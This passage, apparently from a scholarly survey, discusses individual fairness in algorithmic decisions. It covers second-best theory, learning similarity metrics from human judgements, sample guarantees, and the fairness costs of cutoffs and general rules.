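Fairness can have the structure of the two pills. Imagine a justice system whose ideal has two parts: prosecutors bring the same charge for the same conduct, and judges give the same sentence for the same charge. Two burglars have done exactly the same thing, but a prosecutor charges one with an offence that carries four years and the other with an offence that carries two. A judge who keeps to the second part of the ideal sentences them to four years and two. Another judge looks at what they did and gives each of them three years. She has broken the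 rule about charges, so her court meets neither part of the ideal, yet the burglars end up with equal sentences. (If conduct is the right basis for comparing offenders, hers is only an apparent departure from individual fairness, since it shows up only under a metric that compares charges.)

### How far the theorem reaches

Wiens shows that the theorem's proof starts from a failure to meet one of the ideal's own requirements, whatever caused it. He argues that several philosophers have misread the theorem as applying whenever a background assumption of an ideal theory is false. On his reading, an employer can't use the theorem to argue that equal treatment doesn't apply merely because society is unjust. The employer must name a requirement of fairness that is going unmet. Even then, the theorem only removes a reason for meeting the other requirements and gives no reason to abandon them.

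He also thinks the theorem means that people who use an ideal as a target must either give evidence that the ideal is likely to be reached, or compare the realistic options and show that trying to approximate the ideal leads to the best one.

Wiens (2019) argues in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that the theorem applies more widely than most philosophers believe, but that fewer kinds of obstacle trigger it. It applies widely because its proof covers maximising anything that depends on several competing criteria, so it can apply to the choice of principles as well as policies. To show this, he models a society whose overall value is the product of its freedom, equality and security (f × e × s), each on a scale from 0 to 1. More of one means less of the others, according to the formula f + e²s² = 1. In his ideal society, freedom is about 0.67 and equality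 and security are each about 0.76.

Wiens then adds different obstacles. If equality can't rise above 0.6, security should rise to about 0.96 to compensate, and freedom should stay the same. If equality and security require giving up more freedom, the society should have somewhat less of both. Neither adjustment is surprising. The theorem's warning applies only when something prevents the right balance between two of the criteria, such as freedom and security. Wiens concludes that the best society should then also give up the ideal balance between freedom and equality, even though that balance is still achievable.

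The example does not quite support that last step. In this model, both balances are the same equation, f = 2e²s², so a society that has to break one cannot keep the other. Lipsey and Lancaster's general proof doesn't depend on the example, and the distinction between kinds of obstacle is still useful. A shortage of one good thing usually requires predictable compensation elsewhere. Unexpected departures become a serious possibility when an obstacle distorts the relationship between two requirements, as the prosecutor's charges did.

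Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem doesn't apply to the food example, because they assumed that value changes smoothly as conditions change, whereas survival changes abruptly at five units. Approximation can therefore fail in at least two ways, through interactions between conditions and through thresholds, and the theorem covers only the interactions.

Hammerton and Patra see this as a reason to look for a more general account. They describe a saver whose adviser recommends paying an extra $1,000 into a retirement fund because the government will match it. The saver has only $900. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, paying in $900 is the best available choice. If it adds $1,000 only to contributions of at least $1,000, paying in $900 is a mistake, even though it is as close to the ideal as the saver can get. Estlund's account does not cover this case, because it depends on how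 many conditions an option meets, and paying in $900 meets no more conditions than paying in $800.

According to Hammerton and Patra, a person who reasons by approximation ranks options by their likeness in relevant respects and uses that ranking to guess which are better. This can fail in five ways. The person may pick the wrong respects, misdescribe the options, misjudge which are more alike, or wrongly assume that each respect adds value by itself. Even a correct ranking by likeness may also be a poor guide to value. For example, weight predicts the price of plain gold perfectly and the price of gold jewellery fairly well, but it is almost useless for pricing a bangle that Princess Diana wore. Hammerton and Patra see nothing else wrong with approximation, and they doubt that such varied errors should be called a single fallacy.

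### When closeness is a good guide

Approximating the ideal is safest when each improvement has value whatever happens to the other conditions, and when value rises steadily as the distance from the ideal shrinks. If every unit of food gave one more month of life, forty units would provide forty months however the group divided them, and equal shares would be the obvious choice.

Smoothness without independence guarantees only that a procedure close enough to the ideal is almost as good as the ideal. That helps organisations already near the ideal, but most must choose between procedures that are some way from it, and smoothness alone doesn't determine which of those is better.

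Individual fairness has an advantage here because the Lipschitz condition compares chances. Someone whose chance of a loan falls from 0.50 to 0.48 loses 4 percent of what that chance was worth, and a fall to 0.46 doubles the loss. For a single decision, a small gap in chances therefore means a small expected loss. This does not hold when the number is a score and the bank lends to everyone above a cutoff, because a difference of 0.01 between two applicants can then decide which of them gets the whole loan. An auditor who applies the same tolerance to chances and to scores will therefore accept wrongs of very different sizes.

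Defenders of approximation add that the best-known failures are easy to avoid. Someone who knows why people enjoy red wine would not choose a substitute by its colour. Where conditions interact, a careful planner can treat them as one, for example by giving the heart patient both pills or neither, or by reviewing charges and sentences together. In the food example, the planner can count the people who have enough food instead of the units of food. Eight survivors out of ten are closer to the ideal than none, so approximation then gives the right answer.

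This reply is largely right, but to choose the right measure, a person must already know a good deal about what makes one option better than another. Someone who knew all of this could rank the options directly, without referring to the ideal. Wiens concludes that once we know which realistic option is best, learning that it is also the closest to the ideal gives us no further reason to choose it.

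Hammerton and Patra answer that people rarely know so much, and that approximation is useful because it works with partial knowledge. A hospital might be sure that consistency between its doctors matters without knowing how much good each improvement does. The hospital can reasonably start by presuming that more consistency is better, as long as it gives up that presumption when it finds a threshold or an interaction.

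A departure's small size is therefore not enough to justify it. Whoever defends the departure must also say what the affected people lose and whether they lose less as the departure gets smaller.

### Closing a gap without asking what caused it

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that most technical work on fair algorithms can lead to bad remedies, even when its measures of fairness are good. They draw on the distinction in political philosophy between ideal and non-ideal theory. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just society and, in the simplest use of the theory, judge real societies by their distance from it. Non-ideal theorists start from actual injustices, look for their causes and ask who should put them right.

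Fazelpour and Lipton argue that researchers on fair algorithms have been doing ideal theory on a small scale. The researchers choose an ideal, such as individual fairness as Dwork and colleagues define it, or equal results for different groups. They then measure how far a system is from the ideal and adjust the algorithm to reduce the gap, without having to find out why the gap exists.

An earlier study by Lipton and two colleagues examined algorithms meant to select men and women at equal rates without using gender as an input. Such an algorithm can close the gap only by favouring applicants who resemble women in other respects, even irrelevant ones such as hair length. When applied to admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science, the algorithm favoured applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalised those in male-dominated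 subfields such as machine learning. This made the overall rates equal but left women applying to the subfields with the fewest women worse off than before. It also gave future female applicants a reason to avoid those subfields.

Gaps that look the same can have very different causes. In American higher education, the proportions of both Asian and black students differ from the proportion of white students. The gap between Asian and white students appears to favour Asian students, and it arose despite a history of discrimination against them. Discrimination helped to produce the gap between black and white students. A measure that ignores which group is which counts both gaps as the same kind of fault. Fazelpour and Lipton think a college must know the causes before it decides what to change. A college that simply copied a race-blind ideal might abolish affirmative action, which some people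 defend as a second-best policy for a society that is not race-blind.

Knowing the size of a gap also doesn't settle who should close it. If discrimination in schools affects who has good qualifications, an employer's records may show a large gap that the employer did little to create. How much the employer should do about it is a moral question. Researchers have also proved that several group fairness criteria usually cannot all hold at once. Fazelpour and Lipton take these proofs to mean that a single decision-maker in an unjust society cannot remove every disparity by changing its own predictions. Closing one gap may widen another, so somebody has to decide which gaps matter most.

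Defenders of individual fairness can answer part of this criticism. The admissions algorithm went wrong in pursuit of equal rates for groups. It treated two equally able applicants differently because one studied machine learning and the other studied human-computer interaction. This would violate the Lipschitz condition if the metric were based on ability.

But individual fairness does not account for why people differ. Suppose an admissions metric puts two applicants 0.3 apart because one of them attended a school with no mathematics teacher. A college can give them chances of admission 0.3 apart and meet the condition perfectly without ever learning about the school.

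Fazelpour and Lipton accept that many fairness measures are useful for finding disparities that deserve investigation, but they oppose reducing a measured disparity and then calling the result fair. As an example, they cite the hiring company Pymetrics, which used a single measure of group parity to claim that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". They still use ideals, but follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in treating them as hypotheses about what might solve a problem, which people should revise if the solution fails.

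How much anyone needs to know about causes depends on the remedy. A bank that discovers it has lent to one of two matching applicants and refused the other can offer the second a loan today, without first finding out whether the error came from a clerk, a credit bureau or the data behind its scoring system. Research into the causes of a social disparity can take years and end in disagreement, and an organisation allowed to wait for the results has an excuse to do nothing. Knowing the causes matters much more when the bank wants to change its rules for everyone, because a rule aimed at the wrong cause can harm the people it was meant to help, as the admissions algorithm did.

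## Departures forced by missing knowledge

A bank can correct an unequal decision between two matching applicants only if it knows that they match. The Lipschitz condition requires this knowledge for every pair, and 10,000 applicants make almost 50 million pairs. Organisations that fail to meet the condition can therefore argue that nobody gave them the similarity metric and that they had no way to work it out. The strength of that defence depends on how much they could have learned and what it would have cost.

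### Asking people about pairs

People can often recognise an unfair decision without being able to define fairness, so many attempts to find a metric begin by asking about particular cases. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, describe a panel whose members compare pairs of people. For each pair, a member can say that both should be treated the same, that a particular one should do at least as well as the other, or that no constraint applies. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate predictor that keeps violations of these answers below a set limit, giving more weight to answers that more of the panel share. The algorithm never builds a metric, and it allows the answers to contradict one another.

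In a small study using COMPAS records, 43 people judged what would be fair treatment for pairs of individuals. Their views varied a great deal, and so did how much those views conflicted with accurate prediction. This is a problem for anyone hoping to find a single metric that society agrees on, since a different panel might have produced different constraints. But a small fraction of the answers caused most of the conflict with accuracy, so a panel could focus its discussion on those few pairs.

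Few people can say that two applicants are 0.3 apart, so the form of the question they are asked matters too. Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) relies mainly on relative judgements, such as whether one person is more like a second or a third, and needs only a few numerical answers. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) instead tries to learn a metric from ratings of one person at a time, because organisations may already have such ratings. Reusing old ratings saves money, but they carry whatever prejudices the raters had.

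### Learning a metric from the answers

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* uses only relative judgements and allows for mistakes. In its running example, a doctor looks at three chest X-rays and decides whether the first is more like the second or the third in its evidence of pneumonia. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, the chance that the doctor chooses the third is

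exp(d²(1, 2)) / [exp(d²(1, 2)) + exp(d²(1, 3))].

If both are equally far from the first, the chance is 50 percent. The chance rises to 73 percent if the squared distance to the second is larger by 1, and to 95 percent if it is larger by 3.

The method also assumes that the metric is a Mahalanobis distance, which gives fixed weights to features and their combinations, so learning the metric means finding those weights. The algorithm makes a rough estimate from all the answers, then adjusts it in small steps that make the observed answers more probable. The researchers prove that the estimate approaches the true weights as the numbers of people and steps increase.

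The researchers picked a "true" metric at random and generated answers from the model, so no doctors or other judges took part in the experiments. For their synthetic data, with 120 people and 20 features each, they used about half of all possible questions, or roughly 840,000 answers. A person answering one question every five seconds would need 146 eight-hour days.

They then trained a neural network to be fair according to the learned metric and checked it against the true one. Their main measure compares the network's error on each case with its error on a similar case that it handles badly. On the five main data sets, the learned and true metrics gave results within 1 percent of each other.

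The results for the worst-treated pair were much less reliable. The researchers divided the difference in two people's treatment by the distance between them and looked for the largest ratio. With data on credit card customers, this ratio was 2.47 under the learned metric and 0.95 under the true one, so the network was fairer than it looked. In one synthetic data set, it was 13.6 under the learned metric and 26.1 under the true one, so an auditor with only the learned metric would have measured the worst violation at about half its true size. The researchers prefer the average because a tiny error in a small distance can change the largest ratio enormously. That is a good statistical reason, but individual fairness is supposed to protect the people in the worst pair as well.

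### Spreading a few known similarities

When judges have compared only a few people, a program can try to extend their judgements to everyone else. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks. In one of its six networks, the program has to sort 18,333 academic authors into 15 classes. It starts with 50 pairs known to be similar, out of 168 million possible pairs.

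The method alternates between two phases. In the first, a program learns to classify the authors and is penalized for representing the members of a similar pair differently. In the second, another program predicts which other pairs are similar and adds the eight most probable pairs and two random ones to the list. Without the random pairs, the method rarely added anyone new to the list. The experiments ran for 15 rounds.

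On the network used by Salganik and colleagues, the total difference in how the program represented similar people (the "bias" score) was 32,624 without a fairness penalty, 8,021 with the first phase alone, and 2,780 with the full method. Accuracy, measured by an F1 score that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.92 without the penalty, 0.88 with the first phase, and 0.78 with the full method. Salganik and colleagues combine bias and accuracy into one score, with accuracy given 70 percent of the weight, and report that the full method scores higher than the first phase alone, 0.84 versus 0.81. But when their published averages are put into the same formula, the first phase alone scores higher, about 0.90 versus 0.87.

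A lower bias score also does not prove that the program found the right pairs. The random pairs are listed as similar whether or not anyone would judge them so, and treating everyone more alike lowers the score regardless of who is similar. A rival method reduced the bias score to 21 on the same network, but its F1 score was only 0.46.

As in the Bradley-Terry experiments, the expert judgements were simulated. Salganik and colleagues calculated similarity from the same features that the program used for classification, which probably made the similarity judgements easier to extend. When they used half of the features for similarity and the other half for classification, the bias score still fell from 27,114 to 4,023. A real panel might also rely on facts missing from the data, such as a family illness during an exam year, and no program can extend such a judgement from the recorded features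 alone.

### What a sample can guarantee

Even a bank that knows the whole metric has to make decisions about people it has not seen. Suppose it tests a lending rule on 1,000 past applicants and finds no violation in any pair. A trait that one person in 10,000 has will be missing from about nine in ten samples of that size, and when it is missing, the test cannot show how the rule treats people who have it.

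In 2018, Rothblum and Yona relaxed individual fairness to allow up to a share α of random pairs to differ in treatment by more than their distance plus γ. They proved that if a rule meets this condition on a large enough sample, it will very probably meet it in the whole population with slightly larger values of α and γ. The theorem covers any family of rules that is not too flexible. Halving the margins added to both α and γ requires a sample about 16 times as large.

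Their other main theorems show that computers can find such rules efficiently for linear and logistic predictors, two simple and widely used kinds. With enough data, the resulting rule is about as accurate as the best exactly fair rule of the same kind, or better. For logistic predictors, the computing time grows exponentially with how sharply the rule may switch from low chances to high ones.

Even when α is only 0.01, nearly 10 percent of people could each have a valid complaint about 10 percent of the others.

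Rothblum and Yona also use an example to show why they gave up on exact fairness. A list of yes-or-no facts describes each applicant, and the first fact alone determines who will repay. Without a fairness condition, the lending problem is trivial. Under one possible metric, all applicants are at the maximum distance from each other, so any rule is fair. Under another, each applicant has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 whose outcome is the opposite. An exactly fair rule must then give both the same chance, so it can do no better than guess.

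Rothblum and Yona use tools from cryptography to construct the two metrics so that no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. An algorithm that must never be unfair therefore has to allow for hidden counterparts, and it ends up guessing even when there are none. The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Rothblum and Yona admit that the metrics are contrived. Their proof rules out an efficient method that works for every metric, but exact fairness may still be feasible for the metrics people would actually use.

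The relaxed condition avoids this problem because a random pair almost never consists of two counterparts. For the same reason, its guarantee is weak. If the counterparts did exist, a rule could treat every applicant as differently as possible from the one person exactly like them and still satisfy the condition.

### Fewer questions and a weaker promise

Rothblum and Yona assumed that the metric was fully known. In the same year, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, considered a decision-maker who can learn the distances for only a limited random sample of pairs. No such sample can guarantee the exact condition, since two people outside it might be at distance 0. They therefore settle for fairness on average, but for a great many sets of pairs at once. For every set S on a list, they require that

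average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ,

where f(x) is the prediction for person x and τ is a small tolerance. They call this metric multifairness.

The list of sets can be very long, because the number of distances needed grows only with the logarithm of its length. A list of a million sets needs about twice as many distances as a list of a thousand. Each set must still be common enough to appear in the sample. Kim and colleagues also prove that with far fewer distances, any method's predictions become almost useless.

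A short list would give little protection. Suppose it only compares two ethnic groups as wholes, and the average distance between them is large because one has better credit on average. A lender could then rank every member of that group above every member of the other, even unqualified people above qualified ones. Adding the set of pairs of qualified people prevents this. If the average distance in that set and the tolerance are both 0.01, at least 80 percent of its pairs will have a gap no more than 0.1 above their distance.

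The promise covers only groups of people that a fairly simple rule can identify, such as a combination of a few recorded facts. It doesn't protect a single person, or people whose shared disadvantage can't be captured by such a rule.

Both 2018 frameworks were theoretical, and later researchers have worked on different parts of the problem. Ilvento suggested that her method could supply the sampled distances, while Jung and colleagues did without a metric. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, learned metrics from evidence such as hand-picked groups of similar cases. Salganik and colleagues still consider the cost of questioning experts a serious obstacle to Kim and colleagues' approach. Researchers have also made some progress on exact guarantees. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) cites methods from 2023 and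 2025 that certify that deep neural networks are individually fair or train them to be.

### Judges who share a bias

Averaging more people's judgments reduces their independent random errors but not a bias they all share. Suppose a hundred judges estimate the distance between two equally good applicants of different races. If each judge makes an independent random error of about 0.1, the error in their average will be about 0.01. If every judge also places the applicants 0.2 too far apart because of race, the average will be about 0.2 too high, even with a thousand more such judges.

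Fleisher's second objection to individual fairness is that a metric learned from people who have biases they don't know about could make algorithmic bias worse. He cites decades of psychological research on such biases. The Bradley-Terry method has the same weakness. It treats every mistake as random, so collecting more answers brings its estimate closer to what the judges have in common, including their shared prejudices.

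Choosing a mixed panel helps up to a point. In experiments on COMPAS cases, *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (2018) found that its algorithms could keep decisions fair even when half of the judges were biased against a group, and that they worked better with a diverse pool. But Fleisher's argument is about biases that nearly everyone shares, so a panel may not include that many unbiased judges.

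Another option is to avoid the comparisons most open to prejudice. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, thought it virtually impossible for a human judge to compare African-American defendants fairly with defendants from another group. They instead ranked defendants within each group and used those rankings to match people across groups. Judges then don't have to make the hardest comparison, but the method makes the substantial moral assumption that the same rank means the same thing in both groups.

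Fleisher still sees a role for human judgement, since ethics has no other starting point. Philosophers test their intuitions against general principles and revise whichever seems less secure. He recommends checking learned metrics in a similar way against group fairness criteria, which can reveal bias that shows up only in totals. If a metric puts women further from the ideal candidate than men with the same record, comparing hiring rates may expose the problem even if every judge agreed with the metric.

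### Values without a common scale

Fleisher's remaining objection is that some tasks have no correct metric. He describes an admissions committee that cares about student success, intellectual achievement, community and diversity. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and the same SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. She is a slightly better applicant than before, but the committee may reasonably still be undecided.

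If Bridget and Claire had been exactly equal at first, Claire's 20 extra points would have decided between them. Fleisher infers that the committee's values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure covers them. He shows that a metric cannot represent the case. Suppose Alice is the ideal applicant. Since the committee is undecided both before and after the retake, Bridget must be as far from Alice as Claire is at each point. But Claire must be closer to Alice after the retake than before. No set of distances meets all three requirements.

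He considers a few replies. A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked could replace the metric, but it would not show how large the differences are. Philosophers have developed decision theories for incommensurable values, but these require giving up other plausible principles. Defenders might also say that group fairness has the same problem, but he points out that group criteria require knowing only who belongs to which group.

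His argument seems less damaging to the Lipschitz condition than to a complete theory of merit. He assumes that an undecided committee must place two applicants at exactly the same distance from the ideal. But a metric only limits how differently the college may treat people. The college could set Bridget's distance from Alice at 0.1, and Claire's at 0.1 before the retake and 0.095 after it, and place all three very close to one another. It would then have to give them nearly equal chances, which is sensible when the committee can't rank them. The third decimal place would be arbitrary, but it would hardly affect anybody's prospects.

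The objection is stronger when the defensible distances cover a wide range. One reasonable person might put an outstanding violinist and an outstanding chemist 0.1 apart and another might say 0.8, and no further evidence would show who was right. By using a single number, the college would then hide a choice it should make openly. The college could also follow Jung and colleagues and let judges leave a pair unconstrained, although individual fairness would then not limit how differently it treats those two people.

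### Does inability justify a departure?

Exact individual fairness is always possible, because giving everyone equal chances satisfies the condition. A bank with no metric, for example, could allocate its loans by lottery. An organisation therefore cannot excuse a departure by arguing that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But without a metric, the bank cannot guarantee exact fairness while also choosing borrowers well. Its defence has to be that exact fairness would have meant giving up too much, and it has to show what it would have given up.

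Ignorance can still excuse a particular mistake, as it does for the loan officer misled by a credit bureau's error. But not knowing which applicants a scoring system will misjudge does not excuse the managers who adopt it, because their own tests show that it will misjudge some. If it wrongly refuses two good applicants in every hundred, they accepted those refusals when they adopted it. They can therefore justify using it only if the alternatives, including a lottery and human loan officers, would have been worse overall. In that case the system is a justified departure, although the bank should still correct each wrongful refusal it discovers.

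Inability therefore doesn't justify a departure by itself. It limits the available options, and the best of those may be justified.

Ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have known better, so the excuse weakens as finding out gets easier. A bank can't question judges about 50 million pairs, but Kim and colleagues showed that a modest sample can protect a long list of groups on average. A bank that asked about no pairs therefore cannot excuse itself by saying it was unable to ask about all of them.

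How much an organisation should pay for better information depends on the harm it would prevent. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications and wrongly refuses 20 good applicants. Rechecking a file costs $10. Rechecking the 100 applicants with the most unusual histories would cost $1,000 and correct ten errors, at $100 each. Rechecking the other 900 would cost $9,000 and correct five more, at $1,800 each. The lender should recheck every file if a wrongful refusal costs an applicant $2,000, but there is a case for stopping after the first 100 if it costs $1,500. The applicant's loss is the one that matters here, and a lender that considered only its own profits might not recheck any files.

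Sometimes the missing information will arrive soon and the organisation only has to wait. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, calculates how much more an organisation may have to change its scores if it commits early. In his example, five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and people who count as similar may differ by at most 0.05. Under one possible standard, the first person is similar to the second and the third to the fourth. Under another, the second is similar to the third and the fourth to the fifth. Once the organisation knows which standard applies, it can comply without changing any score by more than 0.1. To satisfy both in advance, it must move all the scores to between 0.4 and 0.6, which changes the highest and lowest by 0.4. With n people, the largest change needed can be up to n − 1 times as large if the organisation commits early as it would be if it waited.

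The squeezed scores are fair under either standard but barely distinguish the best candidate from the worst. If a few questions to the community would settle which standard applies, the organisation should ask them before it changes anything. But Shah measures changes in scores, not the harm done by delay. The health office with half the vaccine it needs can't wait for a panel to agree on a metric. It can use its current list this week and a better one for the next delivery.

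An organisation should sometimes decline to select people at all. If a predictor does barely better than chance, using it treats similar people differently for almost no benefit, and a lottery would be fairer. There is also a strong case for not selecting when selection would do serious harm and people are safe without it. A police force that cannot tell whether its risk scores treat similar residents similarly should not use them to choose whose homes to search. But when people need what the organisation provides, declining to select can be just as harmful as selecting badly. A bank that stopped lending until it had a perfect metric would treat its applicants just as Fleisher's imaginary college does when it rejects everyone.

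## Departures made by general rules and cutoffs

An organisation that knows a great deal about people may still choose a rule that ignores most of it, such as a minimum driving age or an exam pass mark. Such rules give opposite results to people who barely differ. If the pass mark is 70, a candidate with 69 fails and a candidate with 70 passes. Any sensible metric would put the two candidates close together, but the difference in their treatment is 1, the largest possible. The examination board can't blame this on missing knowledge, because it could see both scores and chose the pass mark itself.

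### Why the like-cases maxim forbids sharp lines

Applied strictly, individual fairness rules out almost every pass mark. Suppose an exam is marked from 0 to 100, every mark is received by some candidates, and the metric puts neighbouring marks 0.01 apart. The Lipschitz condition then allows candidates with neighbouring marks to differ by at most 0.01 in their probability of passing. If each candidate is certain either to pass or to fail, these probabilities can differ only by 0 or 1, so candidates with neighbouring marks must get the same result. This applies to every pair of neighbouring marks, so either everyone passes or everyone fails.

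*The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) discusses a similar problem in sentencing. A rule that produces only whole numbers of months can't respond smoothly to small differences between cases unless it gives every case the same sentence. Such a rule may still be sensible where simplicity matters more than accuracy, and if it only rounds the results of a smoother rule, no jump is larger than a month. Using smaller steps is an easy way to shrink a departure, but it isn't possible for a driving licence, which a person either has or lacks.

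Johnson and Jordan found the maxim "treat like cases alike" too demanding, partly because of how it applies to sharp lines. In their 2018 draft, as Fleisher describes it, they measure how alike cases are by a distance, much as individual fairness does, and the resulting principle forbids cutoffs such as a driving age. They use their formal version of the maxim to derive both Aristotle's proportionality and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity, which requires judges to decide each case as part of one coherent set of principles. But the formal version also determines the outcome of far more cases than the maxim's supporters would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable.

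Under the Lipschitz condition, a few decisions can settle many others. Suppose a court convicts one defendant and acquits another whose case is as different as possible, at distance 1. A third case lies between them, 0.4 from the acquittal and 0.6 from the conviction. The third defendant's chance of conviction can be at most 0.4 because of the acquittal and must be at least 0.4 because of the conviction, so it is exactly 0.4. The two verdicts also fix the chance of conviction in every other case on the line between them. To satisfy the condition, the court would have to decide these cases by lot, which no decent court would do.

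In the 2018 draft, Johnson and Jordan called the maxim "always either unhelpful or pernicious" as a theoretical principle. They found that versions without a metric were too weak to do much for justice. They allowed some use of the maxim in practice, but only where other values justify it.

This is a strong argument against treating the maxim as an absolute rule, but a weaker one against the view that breaking the maxim is pro tanto unfair. On that view, a sharp line can be the right choice and still leave the people just below it with a complaint that the line's defenders have to answer.

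The seriousness of a complaint about a cutoff depends on what people lose by just missing it. If the driving age is 17, someone born a day later than a friend gets a licence a day later. For that one day only the friend may drive, but everyone waits 17 years. If a school admits children who turn five by 1 September, a child born on 2 September has to wait a whole year, so a one-day difference in age matters much more. Failing an exam that candidates can take only once may affect the rest of a person's life.

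### A pass mark of 70

Exam scores are also imprecise. Suppose scores typically miss a candidate's true level by about 3 marks (a standard error of 3), and one candidate scores 69 and another 71. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, which is more than twice the 2-mark gap. If errors follow a bell curve and the board has no other information, there is about a 32 percent chance that the lower scorer is the better candidate.

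The board could replace the cutoff with a lottery in which the chance of passing rises evenly from 0 at a score of 64 to 1 at a score of 76, two standard errors either side of the old pass mark. Each mark in that range would add one twelfth to a candidate's chance. The candidate with 69 would have 5 chances in 12 and the candidate with 71 would have 7, so the gap in their treatment would fall from 1 to about 0.17. The chance has to rise gradually, because giving everyone between 64 and 76 an even chance would replace one sharp cutoff with two, each with a jump of a half.

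The lottery makes more mistakes than the cutoff. With 100 candidates at each whole mark from 65 to 75, the cutoff passes about 142 people whose true level is below 70 and fails about 92 who are good enough. The lottery raises both numbers to about 183. It also makes results harder to accept. Someone who scores 75 has one chance in 12 of failing, and may see a candidate with 65 pass. Two candidates who both score 70 have the same chance of passing, but one may pass while the other fails. The board also has to convince candidates that the draw was honest.

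A defender of the cutoff can add that the exam already works as a lottery, because scores contain random error. Before the exam, someone whose true level is 69 has a 37 percent chance of scoring at least 70, and someone whose true level is 71 has a 63 percent chance. If the metric compares abilities instead of scores, the gap between these two people's chances of passing is only 0.26 under the ordinary pass mark. This is a good reply for exams, but it doesn't work for age limits, because a birth certificate contains no comparable error.

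Better evidence is often preferable to either method. If both candidates sit a second paper and their averages are still 69 and 71, the chance that the lower scorer is better falls from 32 to 25 percent. The board could save money by retesting only people who scored between 64 and 76. A lottery makes more sense for the last few places at a popular school, for example, where the children near the line have about equally good claims and a mistake does little harm. The philosopher John Broome holds that a chance of getting something partly satisfies a claim to it. For a surgeon's licence, smoother odds would be a weak reason to pass another 41 people who are below the standard.

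### The case for rules

Schauer (2009) explains in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that the law often deliberately gives up the best decision in some cases. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour exists to make driving safe. But a skilled driver can be safe doing 65 on a dry, empty road, and a nervous driver doing 50 in fog is dangerous despite obeying the limit. The limit gets both cases wrong. An instruction to drive safely would get both right if drivers and police officers judged safety well.

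The core of the case for rules is that they are often more predictable and easier to apply than case-by-case judgment. A driver can read a speed limit on a sign but can't predict what speed an officer will consider safe. Checking a date of birth takes seconds, whereas assessing the maturity of every teenager who wants to drive would take a great many psychologists.

Rules also limit the damage that bad officials can do. Suppose an age limit gives the wrong result for 10 in every 100 applicants. Careful officials who assessed each applicant would misjudge 6, and careless or prejudiced ones would misjudge 20. The age limit then results in fewer mistakes if more than about 29 percent of officials are careless or prejudiced. Prejudiced officials' mistakes also fall repeatedly on the same kinds of people. But a rule can have prejudice built into it. A minimum height for police officers, for example,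 excludes most women. Courts may strike down a rule that is too broad, but until they do, the recruiter who applies it has no power to correct it.

Some rules ignore differences between people for the sake of equality. Airports scan everyone's bags, and democracies give each voter one vote, however much or little they know about politics. According to Schauer, courts that follow precedent also treat different cases as if they were alike, but they do so to serve goals other than equality.

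Equality justifies much less than the other reasons do. Treating different people the same never breaks the Lipschitz condition, so a rule such as scanning every bag involves no departure to justify. A driving age treats people differently on either side of a cutoff, so its supporters have to rely on predictability, cost and the weaknesses of officials. If the metric measures how safely people drive, the rule also departs from individual fairness for people far from the cutoff, since a careful 15-year-old can't drive and an equally careful 30-year-old can.

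### Judging each case on its own merits

Aristotle is also a source for the opposite ideal, that officials should judge each person on their own merits, without generalising from similar people who came before. He held that human behaviour is one of the things nobody can speak about correctly in general terms. Binns calls this ideal "individual justice", and German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

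Individual justice can conflict with individual fairness. Suppose two candidates both score 69 and their files are otherwise identical. If the metric uses what is in the files, individual fairness requires the board to give them the same chance. Individual justice requires it to assess each one separately and to consider facts missing from the files, for example that one of them sat the exam the day after her father's funeral. Binns points out that even a system that satisfies individual fairness perfectly still generalises, because it gives everyone with the same recorded features the same result and so, in effect, sorts people into very small groups.

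The board may well decide to pass the bereaved candidate. If another bereaved candidate then applies and the board passes him for the same reason, it has started to make a more detailed rule. If it refuses, he can complain that it treated a similar person better. Supporters of individual justice will say, correctly, that no list of rules could cover every such case, but that doesn't help the board decide what to do about the second candidate.

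Most organisations compromise by setting a rule and letting people ask for exceptions. Binns notes that this is one reason to keep a person involved in automated decisions. Exceptions bring back some of the discretion the rule was meant to remove, and they tend to favour people who know how to ask.

Two philosophers have proposed more modest accounts of what it means to treat someone as an individual. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that it means using all the relevant information reasonably available, including statistics. Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), focuses on autonomy. He thinks decision-makers should give reasonable weight to evidence of how people have shaped their own lives, and should not belittle their ability to make their own choices.

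Both accounts can allow a minimum driving age, because reliable evidence about how an untrained teenager will drive is hard to get. They give less support to an insurer that sets a customer's price by age alone despite having ten years of that customer's spotless driving record. The insurer already has the information, and the record shows how this customer has chosen to drive.

The usual reply to demands for individual treatment is that every assessment generalises. A driving examiner watches someone for less than an hour and infers how that person will drive for decades, because people who did well on the test in the past mostly drove well afterwards. This reply works against individual justice in its pure form, but not against Lippert-Rasmussen's version, which accepts statistics and objects only to ignoring better evidence that is within reach. Whether evidence is within reach depends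 on the resources needed to obtain it, so on his account a rule can become harder to defend as information becomes easier to obtain.

### Replacing sharp lines with a score

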